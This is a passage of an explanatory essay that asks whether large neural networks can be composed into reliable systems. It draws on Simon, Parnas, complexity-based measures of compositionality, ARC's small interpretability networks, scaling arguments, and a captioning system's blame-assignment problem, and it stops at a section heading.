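# Do composable AI systems need compact models? Why large neural networks are hard to combine

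## What it means to compose learned models, and what counts as compact

Composition means building a system by connecting or combining parts that people made, or can study, separately. Most engineering relies on it. A pump designer can buy a motor, read its data sheet and predict how much water the pump will move without opening the motor's casing. A growing share of the parts in software are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The largest contain many billions of trained numbers, and no data sheet explains what those numbers do. Some researchers conclude that composition fails with such parts, and that composable AI systems need models that are compact or divide into small modules. Others reply that companies connect large networks every day, and attribute the difficulty of combining them to something other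 than size.

Both camps use "composable" and "compact" in several senses. Two networks can be composable in the sense that they run together, even if nobody can predict what the pair will do. A model can be compact by one measure and very large by another.

### Networks, parameters and interfaces

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying, adding and, at certain points, replacing negative results with zero. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. Training adjusts them slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

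A specimen small enough to print comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, published in January 2026. One of them has ten parameters. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and gives the position of the second-largest, which with only two numbers means the smaller. ARC's researchers also wrote a version by hand in which every parameter is +1 or −1 and the answer is always right. It keeps two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, both zero at the start. On reading an input *x* it updates both at once:

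$$a \leftarrow \max(0,\,-a+b+x), \qquad b \leftarrow \max(0,\,a-b-x)$$

After the second input, *a* − *b* is the score for "first position" and *b* − *a* is the score for "second position". If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the 3 sets *a* to 3, the 5 changes *a* to 2, and *b* stays at 0 throughout. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 was. A language model is a large network trained to predict text, and it does the same general kind of arithmetic with billions of parameters. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again.

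An interface is whatever passes between two parts, whether numbers, text, or a typed data structure such as a form with one field for a date and another for an amount. A specification states which outputs are correct for which inputs, and people can use it without looking inside the part. The ten-parameter network has an interface, two numbers in and two scores out, and a specification that fits on one line. Many systems have only an interface. When one language model sends text to another, for example, the engineers have decided that text will pass between them but not what it should say.

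### Running, training and reasoning

It is easy to run a network that transcribes spoken French together with one that translates written French into English, because the translator accepts any text the transcriber produces.

Training them together asks for more. Someone has to adjust the parameters of both so that the final English improves, and this requires a way of tracing an error in the English back through the interface to the transcriber. (An engineer can also join some networks by merging, which combines their parameters into one network. Nothing then passes between the parts, because only one part remains.)

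Compositional reasoning about the pair means deducing what the whole system does from short descriptions of its parts and their connections. Suppose the transcriber's description is "gets 95 words in 100 right on clear speech" and the translator's is "reliable on grammatical French". The translator will often receive a French sentence with one wrong word in it, and neither description covers that case. The pair runs, and a team with enough data could train it, but nobody can work out from the two descriptions how good the English will be.

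Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) treats this difficulty as the mark of a complex system. Even if the parts and the laws of their interaction determine everything the whole does, inferring the whole's behavior from them may be far from trivial. Simon used the term "pragmatic holist" for someone who believes that nothing exists beyond the parts but in practice has to study the system as a whole. Most people who work with chains of language models study them this way, whatever they believe in principle.

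Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar elements. It is a property of a single speaker or network, so it differs from composing learned models. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts a toy case from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which give a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and the rule for joining them, while another has memorised a hundred separate meanings. The two are indistinguishable on those hundred sentences. Evans's test was to introduce a new name in one sentence and see whether the speaker then understands it with the other predicates. The speaker who knows the rule does, but the one who memorised the meanings has no basis for doing so.

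An undivided network, one trained as a whole without modules imposed by its designers, might pass Evans's test perfectly even though nobody can predict how it will behave as part of a larger system. Conversely, an accounting system built from well-specified programs is easy to reason about, even though none of the programs generalises. So evidence that language models recombine words well does not settle whether engineers can combine language models well, and people arguing about "compositionality" often confuse the two questions.

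### What makes a part a module

Simon's account of modularity starts with heat flow in a building. The outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. The cubicles all start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Some days later, the whole building is at one temperature.

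We can make this exact with a table that lists, for every pair of cubicles *i* and *j*, the rate *r*<sub>ij</sub> at which heat flows between them per degree of temperature difference. If the cubicles are grouped by room, the large rates sit in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every rate outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. Simon called a system with such a table nearly decomposable. It follows that each room behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods depends on the others only through an aggregate, here each room's average temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough, so a building of fifty rooms with ten cubicles each needs fifty readings instead of five hundred, with almost no loss of information.

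Near-decomposability is a matter of degree that depends on the choice of ε. It is also a strong requirement. Simon noted that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems meet it, though a great many natural ones do. He left open the possibility that complex systems without this structure may escape human observation and understanding. Trained networks could be such systems, because training selects parameters for performance rather than for separation between internal parts.

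Simon also illustrates the benefit of separability with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a faulty lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs only about five hundred. The clicks let the burglar test each dial separately, and being able to test parts separately is much of what engineers want from composition.

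In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1972) considered modules from the point of view of the people who must write and change them. His example was a program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line (by repeatedly moving the first word to the end) and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design makes each processing step a module (input, rotation, sorting, output and a controller). Nearly all of these modules work directly on the stored text, which is packed four characters to a machine word, so a change to the packing requires a change to all of them. In the alternative design, one module stores the lines and the others get text from it by calling functions such as "character *c* of word *w* in line *r*", so only the storage module has to change if the packing does.

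Both designs work. Parnas pointed out that the two programs could be identical after assembly, instruction for instruction, because the assembled version is needed only for running, while people use other versions to change and understand the program. The designs differ only in who has to know what. Parnas named his criterion information hiding, meaning that each module hides one design decision from all the others. He acknowledged that the gain in comprehensibility was his subjective judgement. He also criticized his own better design for specifying the order in which its rotation module produced rotations. No other module required that order, and specifying it ruled out some good ways of building the module.

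Simon's criterion concerns how strongly parts act on one another, and Parnas's concerns how much a person must know about one part to work on another. A module in the full sense satisfies both, with many internal connections and only a few, well-defined connections to the rest of the system. A language model behind a text box hides its internals well, since its users need to know nothing about its parameters. But its callers usually do not know exactly what they will get back, as the callers of Parnas's storage module did.

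### Four senses of "compact"

People who call for compact models may mean any of these:

- The model has few parameters. This is the easiest property to count, which may be why so much of the debate is about it.
- The model has a short description. Its description length, the length of the shortest program or text that specifies it, is small.
- The part has few inputs, so that its output depends on only a handful of quantities.
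- The part has a narrow task, such as reading the date off an invoice. This is a fact about the job that people give the part more than about the part itself.

A model with few parameters has a fairly short description, because the list of parameters is itself a description. For example, 432 parameters at 32 bits each take at most 13,824 bits to describe. Having few inputs also limits the length of the description, because a table of all the cases is enough. Ten yes-or-no inputs need a table of 1,024 rows, but 300 need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this limit is useful only when there are few inputs. Functions built from parts with few inputs are also easier to learn from examples. A narrow task guarantees very little about the length of the description, since even a single task like preparing a tax return can involve a very long list of rules.

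Simon observed that a description can be simpler than the thing it describes. He specified a square of 64 letters, made of repeating blocks, in 35 symbols by naming each block once and reusing the name. A structure with no redundancy is its own simplest description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. K(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y* as input.

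Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, used these quantities to define how compositional a representation is. The representation Z is a table of the internal numbers that a network (or a brain) produces, one row per input. Suppose that the shortest program for Z first writes a short string of symbols, a "sentence", for each row, and then applies a rule *f* that turns sentences into rows. Call the collected sentences W. The score is

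$$C(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W)}, \qquad K(Z\mid W)=K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)$$

The denominator is the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections for the rows it gets wrong. A high score means the representation can express a lot (a large numerator) through a simple rule on reusable parts (a small denominator). The sentences and the rule come from the shortest program, so researchers can't choose them to raise the score. A second version of the score uses a language fixed in advance, such as English.

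One of the paper's experiments can be worked by hand. There are 64 objects, each with two attributes that take eight values, such as eight colours and eight shapes. Picking out one object takes log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 6 bits, so K(Z), the length of a list of all the objects, is 64 × 6 = 384 bits. A language describes each object in two words from a vocabulary of eight. If the words match the objects arbitrarily, the only rule is the full table, so K(Z | W) is also 384 bits and the score is 1, the lowest possible. If the first word always gives the colour and the second the shape, the rule is two dictionaries, each with eight entries of 3 bits. They take 48 bits in total, ignoring a short fixed program, and the score is about 8. With five attributes, the full table needs 491,520 bits and the five dictionaries need 120, for a score of 4,096.

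Elmoznino and colleagues then measured a language that two networks had developed, one describing objects and the other identifying them. After ordinary training the language scored 1, meaning that it had no description shorter than the complete list. Networks trained in this kind of game usually communicate successfully, so two networks can learn and work together without a compact shared code. The score rose when the researchers periodically reset the networks and taught each new generation from the sentences of the last, which favours languages that are easy to learn.

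Under this definition, a representation scores high when a short rule produces a rich output. Advocates of compactness tend to miss that simplicity alone is not enough. A representation that outputs the same vector for every input has a tiny description but scores badly because it expresses nothing. Modules help because a program needs to define each of them only once, however often it uses them. However, no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, and on real networks the researchers estimated only the version of the score with a fixed language. The definition also covers only representations, not systems that engineers assemble from separate models.

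### Where the senses come apart

| Part | Few parameters? | Short description? | Few inputs? | Narrow task? | Useful summary of its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash function | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, for predicting outputs |
| Random table, 16 bits to 16 bits | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ten-parameter network, each neuron copied 1,000 times | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
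| ARC's trained 432-parameter network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

A cryptographic hash function takes a message of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. A competent programmer can write a standard one in a page or two of code. Yet changing one letter of the message produces a string that looks unrelated to the first, and nobody knows a better way to find the output for a new message than to run the function.

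The theory behind this is firmest for a close relative of the hash function, the pseudorandom generator, which is a short program that stretches a small random seed into a long string. The 2009 survey *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* notes that the output must have low Kolmogorov complexity, since the seed and the program together describe it. But no feasible test separates the output from true randomness, ordinary file compression almost never shrinks it, and an observer with limited computing power would never discover the short description. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines epiplexity as the amount of structure in data that an observer with limited time can extract. For the output of cryptographic generators, epiplexity stays nearly constant while the apparent randomness is close to the maximum. Hash functions have no matching proof, but their designers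 aim for the same effect.

Simon distinguished process descriptions, such as recipes, which give the steps that produce a thing, from state descriptions, such as blueprints, which give its properties. A hash function's code is an excellent process description. Someone reasoning about a larger system usually wants a state description, but no useful one exists for a hash function's individual outputs. Engineers still build with hash functions constantly, because they rely on only two simple guarantees, that equal messages give equal fingerprints and that finding two different messages with the same fingerprint is infeasible. A part can be easy to compose even if its detailed behavior is unpredictable, provided that the guarantees people need are short and hold.

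The random table fails in another way. Its 65,536 rows of 16 random bits each total 1,048,576 bits. Fewer than one such table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table, because there are too few short programs to describe more of them. Elmoznino and colleagues use the same kind of arbitrary mapping as their basic example of a representation that is not compositional. The table has few inputs and a single task, and anyone can look up any row at once, but establishing something about all the rows requires reading every one.

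It is easy to construct a large network that computes a simple function. If we replace each of the two internal neurons in ARC's hand-built network with a thousand copies and divide every outgoing parameter by a thousand, the new network gives exactly the same answers. It has 4,006,000 parameters, 400,000 times as many as the original.

The case is less clear-cut for real networks, but their parameter counts also overstate their description length. Elmoznino and colleagues estimated description length in their experiments with prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender transmits the first few data items in full, and both sides train on them. The network then predicts the next item, so the sender transmits only a correction, and the corrections get shorter as the predictions improve. At the end, the receiver has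 all the data and an identical trained network, although the sender never transmitted any parameters. The total number of bits sent, minus the bits the finished network would still need to encode the data, approximates the network's description length. By this measure, a huge network is simple if it learns quickly. Elmoznino and colleagues, citing earlier work, hold that large networks often learn remarkably compressible solutions.

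That is good evidence against equating size with complexity, but weaker evidence about understanding. A description made of training data and a training program is a recipe, like the text of the hash function. Someone could use it to rebuild the network, but it would give them little help in predicting what the network will do. A part is opaque when it has no *known* description short enough to reason with. It remains opaque if a short description exists but nobody has found it, or if the description is the wrong kind, such as a recipe.

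The last row of the table is the strongest counterexample to the hope that small parts will be transparent. ARC's 432-parameter network takes ten numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, with 95.3% accuracy on random inputs. It is compact in all four senses. ARC's test of understanding is whether people can deduce a network's accuracy from its parameters, instead of measuring it on samples. ARC deduced an error rate of about one in 13,000 for the trained ten-parameter network, which matches the measured rate. It mostly succeeded with a 32-parameter network, but not with the 432-parameter one. ARC worked out what five of that network's sixteen neurons do (one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent), but most of the other eleven are densely connected to one another, and the number of separate cases to check grows exponentially with the length of the computation.

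This is a demanding standard, and for many purposes it is enough to know that a part is right about 95 times in 100 on random inputs. But that figure doesn't guarantee the same accuracy once a neighbouring part starts sending numbers with a different pattern. ARC also built a network for the same task by hand, with 22 neurons and, by the same count, 726 parameters. It has ten features that each hold the maximum of the sequence with one number left out, and it is 99% accurate. It is larger and more accurate than the trained network, and its designers can explain how it works.

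## The argument that large networks cannot be composed

People who say that large networks cannot be composed usually mean language models and similar networks, not special cases like ARC's 432-parameter network or the one padded with copied neurons. Some are software engineers who cannot see how to verify a system that contains such a network. Others are AI researchers who think that intelligence consists largely of combining small models, and that one large network is unsuitable for that.

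### Boiten's case from software engineering

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, made the engineers' case in an article for BCS, the British professional body for computing. He spent his first twenty years of research on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to show that a program meets a precise specification. The field depends on compositionality, the property that lets engineers reason about a whole system from its parts. For example, one team can verify a sorting routine once, and every later user can rely on the result.

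Boiten calls the behaviour of large networks emergent. Like Simon's complex systems, these networks are hard to explain as a whole, even though a precise formula determines what each neuron does. Boiten points out that "emergent" and "compositional", as he defines them, are almost exact opposites.

Nothing inside the network corresponds to one part of its job, so a team cannot divide the work of building it or test the parts separately. Test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests have exercised, is meaningless when every input exercises the whole network. Retraining to fix one error may introduce others anywhere. Engineers can still test the finished system, but it has so many possible inputs that Boiten compares any set of tests to a drop in the ocean. Many networks also give varying answers to the same input, so passing a test shows that such a network can answer correctly,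 but not how often it will.

The article conflates the claim that a network has no usable parts with the claim that a network cannot be a usable part of something else. A solid steel bolt has no parts, yet engineers build with bolts because the data sheet gives their strength. The lack of internal structure that Boiten describes makes a network hard to build and repair in pieces, but whether it can serve as a component depends on what people can say about its external behaviour.

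Boiten partly accepts this. He concludes that current networks can serve as components of larger systems, within limited scopes where people can reliably detect and manage the errors, and in fields like weather prediction where everyone expects probabilities. He also admits that formal methods have struggled with emergent properties of ordinary software, such as security and the use of memory and other resources. A conventional program can have a perfect specification of its output and still surprise its users with how much memory it uses when ten other programs are running.

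### Byrnes's doubt about gluing models together

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, considered how composition relates to intelligence in a 2020 post, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (a transformer is the type of network behind most language models). He was interested in generative models, which predict what examples of a thing look like. For instance, a program can recognise a handwritten digit by holding ten generative models, one per digit, and choosing the one that best accounts for the image.

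Ten models are enough for digits, but the world contains far too many combinations of things to have a separate model for each, so models have to combine. Models of "purple" and "jar" can form a model of a purple jar because their predictions are compatible, whereas models of "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other and cannot be combined. Byrnes doubted that anyone could easily combine typical deep generative networks in this way, whether in sequence, side by side in space, or as different features of one object. A program would also need a fast way to search for the right combination. He acknowledged that many papers he had not read might address the problem, and there is a substantial literature on combining generative models.

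In the post, Byrnes claimed more generally that the arithmetic of neural networks is extremely inefficient for some kinds of information processing. His example was tree search, in which a game-playing program explores possible continuations before it moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero searches this way because engineers programmed it to. He guessed that a generic network that had to discover the method in training and imitate it might be a million times less efficient.

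Byrnes had "very low confidence" in all this and nearly deleted the post instead of publishing it. He later corrected the general claim after a discussion with the essayist Gwern Branwen. He still held that every *specific* architecture or learning algorithm performs some kinds of processing very badly, but said he should not have made the claim about the arithmetic of deep networks in general, because that category was too vague. According to a 2023 notice, readers should not assume that he still agrees with most of the post.

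After the correction, the general claim offers little support for the argument that large networks cannot be composed. If every architecture is bad at something, so is any architecture made of small models, so the claim has nothing to do with size. The tree-search example is even evidence that networks can be composed. AlphaZero joins a trained network to a hand-written search program through a narrow interface. The network scores positions and outputs candidate moves, and the search program selects which lines to explore. Byrnes himself mentioned networks "plus other stuff" as a way around the limits he had in mind.

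### Proposals for many small models

Advocates of small models want models that combine as simply as equations do. *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, gives the example of *x* = 15 + *z* and 3*x* + 4 = *y*. Substituting the first into the second gives *y* = 3*z* + 49, a new model that nobody had to train or test. This works because *x* means the same thing in both equations. With two neural networks, one could feed the output of one into the other, but this would not produce a new formula to read. The essay concludes that nobody has yet made neural networks composable and exact enough, but it predicts that any solution will include them because equations cannot start from camera pixels.

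*How To Build A Brain* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes building machine intelligence by composing simple models of physical objects rather than by composing artificial neurons. Its main example is a volume of gas. The gas contains a vast number of particles, but three variables (temperature, pressure and density) summarize its effects on its surroundings, so a model can leave out the particles. The general idea is the Markov blanket, the set of variables that statistically separates an object from its environment. Once these variables are known, the object's interior gives no further information about what is outside, so a model of the boundary can replace a model of the whole object.

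The gas casts doubt on Boiten's opposition between emergence and compositionality. Its behaviour also arises from countless tiny interactions that nobody tracks, yet engineers combine it with pistons and valves. Besides a boundary, there must be a simple equation for how the boundary variables change, as Jeff Beck, a co-author of the white paper, explains in Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models* (2025). A language model's boundary is the text that goes in and comes out, but nobody has anything like the gas laws for that text.

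Objects also need a common way to describe their interactions. If every pair of object types needed its own rule, a world with 1,000 types would need 499,500 rules, and nobody could predict how two objects would interact without having seen it happen. Mechanics solves this with forces. Each type needs only one description of the forces it exerts and how it responds to them, so 1,000 descriptions cover all the pairs. Ramstead and colleagues want to extend the idea of a force to other kinds of interaction.

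Beck calls this the "lots of little models" approach. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that engineers could train some object models on the insides of houses and others on parks, then put both sets into one environment. A scene would run like a video game, which has a large library of objects and simulates only the ones it needs. In his example, a system that manages a warehouse encounters a cat for the first time. Its predictions fail, so it stops and sends a picture to a server with a huge bank of models. The server sends back seven or eight candidates, and the system watches the animal for a while, keeps the cat model and discards the others. In a later Machine Learning Street Talk interview, *Agency and Energy Based Models* (2026), Beck compares such models to Lego bricks, which connect in fixed ways and let people build things that never existed.

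Each model is compact in that it has few variables at its boundary, but the whole collection is very large. Beck estimates that one scene might call for 10,000 models, and the server's bank would have to hold many more.

Beck and his co-authors also have a commercial interest in this technology, which their employer, Noumenal Labs, is developing. Their white paper lists video-game assets, robot training and financial analysis as uses for it. The paper sets out design principles but reports no experiments, so it doesn't test Beck's assurance that the house and park models would still work together. He acknowledges that most work in active inference, the research tradition the company draws on, has used small toy worlds.

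A proposal from Princeton University, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), is closer to existing technology. It would replace single general models with "societies" of specialised language models, each responsible for a field such as diabetes or circuit design. A small general model, the orchestrator, splits up a user's question and sends the pieces to the right specialists. A separate stage then checks the combined answer, for instance against clinical guidelines or with a program that verifies proofs. With standard interfaces, a hospital could add a model for a rare disease without retraining the others. When something went wrong, engineers could often trace the fault to one specialist, the orchestrator, a message between them or the final check. Belova and colleagues contrast this with large general models, in which they describe knowledge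 and capabilities as "deeply entangled".

The paper's best evidence is about specialists working alone. One group trained a 14-billion-parameter medical model on questions that take one to three steps through a network of medical facts. The model could then answer questions that take four or five steps, and on the hardest ones it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much larger general models. The paper's evidence for societies of specialists is weaker. It cites a system that improved performance by 1.8% to 8.2% by routing tasks to models of suitable size.

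The specialists would have 3 to 32 billion parameters. Even the smallest would be about seven million times as large as the 432-parameter network that defeated ARC, so nobody should expect to reason with its parameters. Belova and colleagues warn that specialists that exchange only free text will misunderstand one another, duplicate work and make inconsistent assumptions. The design's composability comes from its interfaces and checks, and there is no obvious reason these could not be used with larger models. Smaller specialists would still be cheaper to run and replace.

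### The argument in five premises

These authors emphasise different things, but their points fit into one argument:

1. To reason about a whole system, people need a summary of what each part does.
2. The summary must be much shorter than the part.
3. Large trained networks have no such summary.
4. Anyone who wants to reason about a system that contains them must therefore examine the whole system at once.
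5. The cost of doing so soon becomes prohibitive as systems grow.

The argument could conclude that large networks cannot be composed or, more weakly, that people can run them together but cannot reason about the result. All five premises are about reasoning, so they support only the weaker conclusion, and AlphaZero is enough to refute the stronger one. Boiten's article contains both conclusions. In his list of problems, he says that nobody can develop or reuse networks as components, but in his closing paragraph he describes conditions under which people can use them that way. Beck also mentions toolkits that let large models communicate through language. His objection that language describes the world badly is about the quality of the interface.

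**A summary of each part.** Refuting this premise would require establishing facts about a system without any summary of its parts. The nearest case is a system with a reliable checker at the end. Suppose a language model writes mathematical proofs and a checking program rejects every faulty one. Every proof that leaves the system is then valid, however the language model behaves. Boiten's exception for detectable errors relies on this, as does the verification stage that Belova and colleagues propose. Defenders of the argument can reply that both parts still have summaries, since the checker "accepts only valid proofs" and the language model "produces text". That saves the premise, but it also means that a part's summary can be almost empty if another part guarantees the result. Neither summary predicts how often the system will produce a proof.

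The requirement that a summary be much shorter than the part it describes does not hold for small parts. The equation *x* = 15 + *z* is its own summary, and it composes perfectly. For large parts, a practical way of reasoning with very long summaries would refute the requirement. Critics can point out that computers handle descriptions too long for any person to read. Defenders answer that a summary that leaves nothing out saves no work. A list of every particle's position would describe a gas completely but would be useless to someone designing a piston. The premise seems right if "short" means short enough for the person or program doing the reasoning.

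Most of the disagreement is about whether large trained networks have short, accurate and useful summaries. A single network that has one would refute the premise as a claim about all large networks. Critics usually start from other opaque parts that people compose successfully. A hospital manager schedules surgeons without knowing anything about their neurons, and a programmer writes software for a chip with billions of transistors from a manual that lists its instructions.

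Defenders reply that neither case resembles a language model. The chip's designers worked from a specification and tested its blocks separately, and the manual is accurate because they built the chip to match it. Surgeons have passed examinations and hold licences, and their colleagues have practised predicting other people all their lives. Belova and colleagues add that human specialists coordinate through medical records, technical specifications and regulatory standards.

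These distinctions are fair, but the reply about surgeons implies that opacity alone cannot prevent composition. A surgeon's brain is at least as opaque as a language model, yet licences and records outside the brain make surgeons predictable enough to work with. For such reasons, the software-engineering researcher Christian Kästner blames missing specifications rather than size.

The premise could also mean either that no adequate summary of a large network can exist or that people have not found one yet. Boiten needs the first reading, because he says that his objections rest on foundational reasons and not on a temporary gap in technology. The difficulty of explaining networks shows only the second, which is enough to make composition hard today but is little evidence that it will stay hard.

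**Examining everything at once.** Even if a network has no good summary, engineers may not have to examine the whole system at once. When the program that transcribes spoken French feeds the one that translates it into English, and the English is wrong, an engineer can read the French. If the French is right, the fault lies with the translator. This requires a record of that run, not a summary of all possible runs. The premise would be false if engineers could reliably confine the effects of an unsummarised network in this way. Defenders of the premise can reply that tracing a failure afterwards is different from predicting it, and that a message may look correct to an engineer while the receiving model interprets it differently. Both points are true, but engineers can still trace a failure to one part of a system even if they cannot predict the system's behaviour by studying its parts separately.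 That is a better position than the premise suggests.

The argument also relies on the premise that testing takes enormously more work when nobody can test the parts separately, as with Simon's ten-dial safe. An easy way to test whole systems would refute this premise, and random testing may be one. If a system passes 3,000 independent random tests without a failure, people can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand times, because a system that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The number of tests is the same whether the system has one part or a hundred. A sample that Boiten would call a drop in the ocean can therefore be large enough to estimate average error rates, and a large sample also accounts for answers that vary from run to run.

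Defenders of the argument still have good replies. The guarantee holds only if the tests resemble the system's real use, and showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes three million tests. The guarantee also covers only the assembly that was tested. If a system has ten parts and each comes in five versions, there are 9,765,625 possible systems, and a team that can test only whole systems must repeat the tests for each one it wants to use. With adequate summaries, it would need to examine just 50 parts. That much testing of whole systems may be acceptable for a product whose design rarely changes, but it is far too much for a catalogue of interchangeable parts, which is what Beck and the Princeton group hope to have.

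### The argument from scaling

Other critics could accept every premise and still advise against building from small parts, because systems that people divide by hand tend to perform worse in the long run. Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson*, from seventy years of AI research, that general methods which exploit computing power eventually outperform others by a large margin because computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers who build their own knowledge into a system may gain in the short term, but far more computing power soon becomes available to methods that can use it.

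Sutton's second point applies to Beck's programme. Sutton considers the contents of minds irredeemably complex and urges researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. Beck wants to build in two of these, objects and symmetries. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that a system could discover the symmetries of physical space by brute force, but that as a mathematician he would rather build them in from the start.

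Gwern Branwen, who had corrected Byrnes, made the case at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He wrote it in response to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without having been designed to. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that, once researchers have an architecture that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train larger networks on more varied data. Branwen contrasts it with a weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, in which researchers reproduce the brain module by module. The modules may be huge, but researchers must still invent and assemble them.

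Branwen suggests that size helps because a large network contains countless smaller sub-models whose individual errors average out, which favours simple solutions. For example, a sub-model that memorises sums does well at first. With enough data, the list of sums becomes too long to store, and the simplest sub-model that still predicts correctly is one that does arithmetic. If he is right, at least some of what a large network does has a short description. But this is a conjecture about why training succeeds, and an engineer cannot use it to work out which sub-model will handle a given input.

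Branwen expected large models to remain composable, as components that engineers could plug into other systems to supply an understanding of language and the world. He also asked whether people would soon be discussing giant networks as the backbone of agents that learn and plan, and a note added in 2025 gives the answer "Roughly, yes".

The record of scaling is strong evidence about which systems perform best, but the five premises concern which systems people can reason about. A network may outperform every rival and still lack a data sheet. Scaling does change the trade-off involved in acting on the argument. If dividing a system into parts that people can summarise makes it less capable, engineers have to decide how much capability to give up. If one general model can do the work of ten specialised ones, there may also be fewer parts to connect.

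Defenders of modular systems question how much the record proves. Byrnes observed that even if the best solution to a problem is always a general method that uses a lot of computing, as Sutton's lesson suggests, not every such method will solve every problem. His example was a fully connected network, the simplest design, which he said could not match a transformer however much computing it had. Branwen reports that such networks work surprisingly well for many tasks at scale, which weakens Byrnes's example but does not refute his reasoning.

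Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. Salatiello infers that, because good built-in assumptions have to suit the problem, researchers should build specialised modules instead of one general architecture. The theorem is too weak to support this conclusion because it averages over all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern, while the problems people care about may have enough in common for one architecture to suit them all. Salatiello also observes, more convincingly, that large networks already have some modular structure. They consist of stacked layers, and in a mixture of experts, a router activates only some blocks of the network for each input. Boiten's assumption that every computation involves the entire system is therefore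 false for mixture-of-experts networks.

Beck agrees that scale was a major cause of recent progress, and thinks people give the transformer too much credit. He cites Mamba, which has a different architecture but achieved many of the same abilities once its developers made it large. This could encourage Noumenal Labs, because object-centred models might also improve with size. It could equally mean that architecture matters little, in which case building in objects would not improve performance. Beck also grants that large networks must already contain some implicit notion of objects, since otherwise they would not work.

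The white paper partly accommodates Sutton's argument. Ramstead and colleagues want a program to discover objects, types and rules of interaction from data, rather than having people list them by hand, and would fix in advance only the form that these take. But they say this requires building a great deal of structure into the model. That structure assumes that the world divides into objects with few interactions at their boundaries. A cat in a warehouse fits that description well, but it is less clear what the objects would be in a contract or a medical history, which are the kinds of material people now give to language models.

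## Missing specifications as a rival explanation

According to the argument from size, large networks lack usable summaries because they are large. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue instead, in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, that learned parts combine badly because nobody can specify what each part should output. This could be as true of a small model as of a large one.

People usually turn to machine learning when they cannot write down the rule for a task. Nobody has defined a good photo caption, for example, so developers train models to imitate captions that people wrote. *Specifications* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of specification that are missing in such cases. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification provides what someone needs to check an answer. Both are ambiguous for most tasks that people give to language models,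 partly because people describe these tasks in ordinary language.

### A caption that nobody can be blamed for

Kästner and colleagues take their main example from Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, who studied a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three learned parts, which run in order:

1. The detector, a neural network for images, lists words that seem to fit the picture, each with a score. It knows only the 1,000 commonest words in its training captions.
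2. The language model turns those words into the 500 likeliest sentences without access to the picture. It is a maximum-entropy model, an older and much simpler kind than the networks behind today's chatbots.
3. The ranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks one.

The system looks at first like a textbook decomposition, because its interfaces are clear and separate teams could build its parts. It still captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph showed no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57. The language model had built an odd sentence around the word and placed it 108th out of 500. The ranker had then selected that sentence despite the low-scoring word.

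Each part can be defended. The detector's low score signalled doubt, the language model should never have received the word, and the ranker had no really good sentence near the top of its list. The question of fault can't be settled because nobody had decided beforehand how low the detector must score an absent object or how much nonsense the ranker must catch.

Kästner and colleagues contrast this with a program that prepares tax returns. One part computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the text of the return. If the return is wrong, a programmer checks whether each part's output follows the tax rules for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income part is at fault.

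Blame can be defined without a specification for each part. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which concerns systems of several agents, places the failure at the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. This requires a standard only for the final result. In the blender, the ranker is entirely to blame if at least one of the 500 sentences was acceptable, because the system could still have recovered until the ranker acted. This definition gives a definite answer but is not much use for repairs, since it assigns no blame for earlier mistakes that a later part might have caught.

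### Repairing one part at a time

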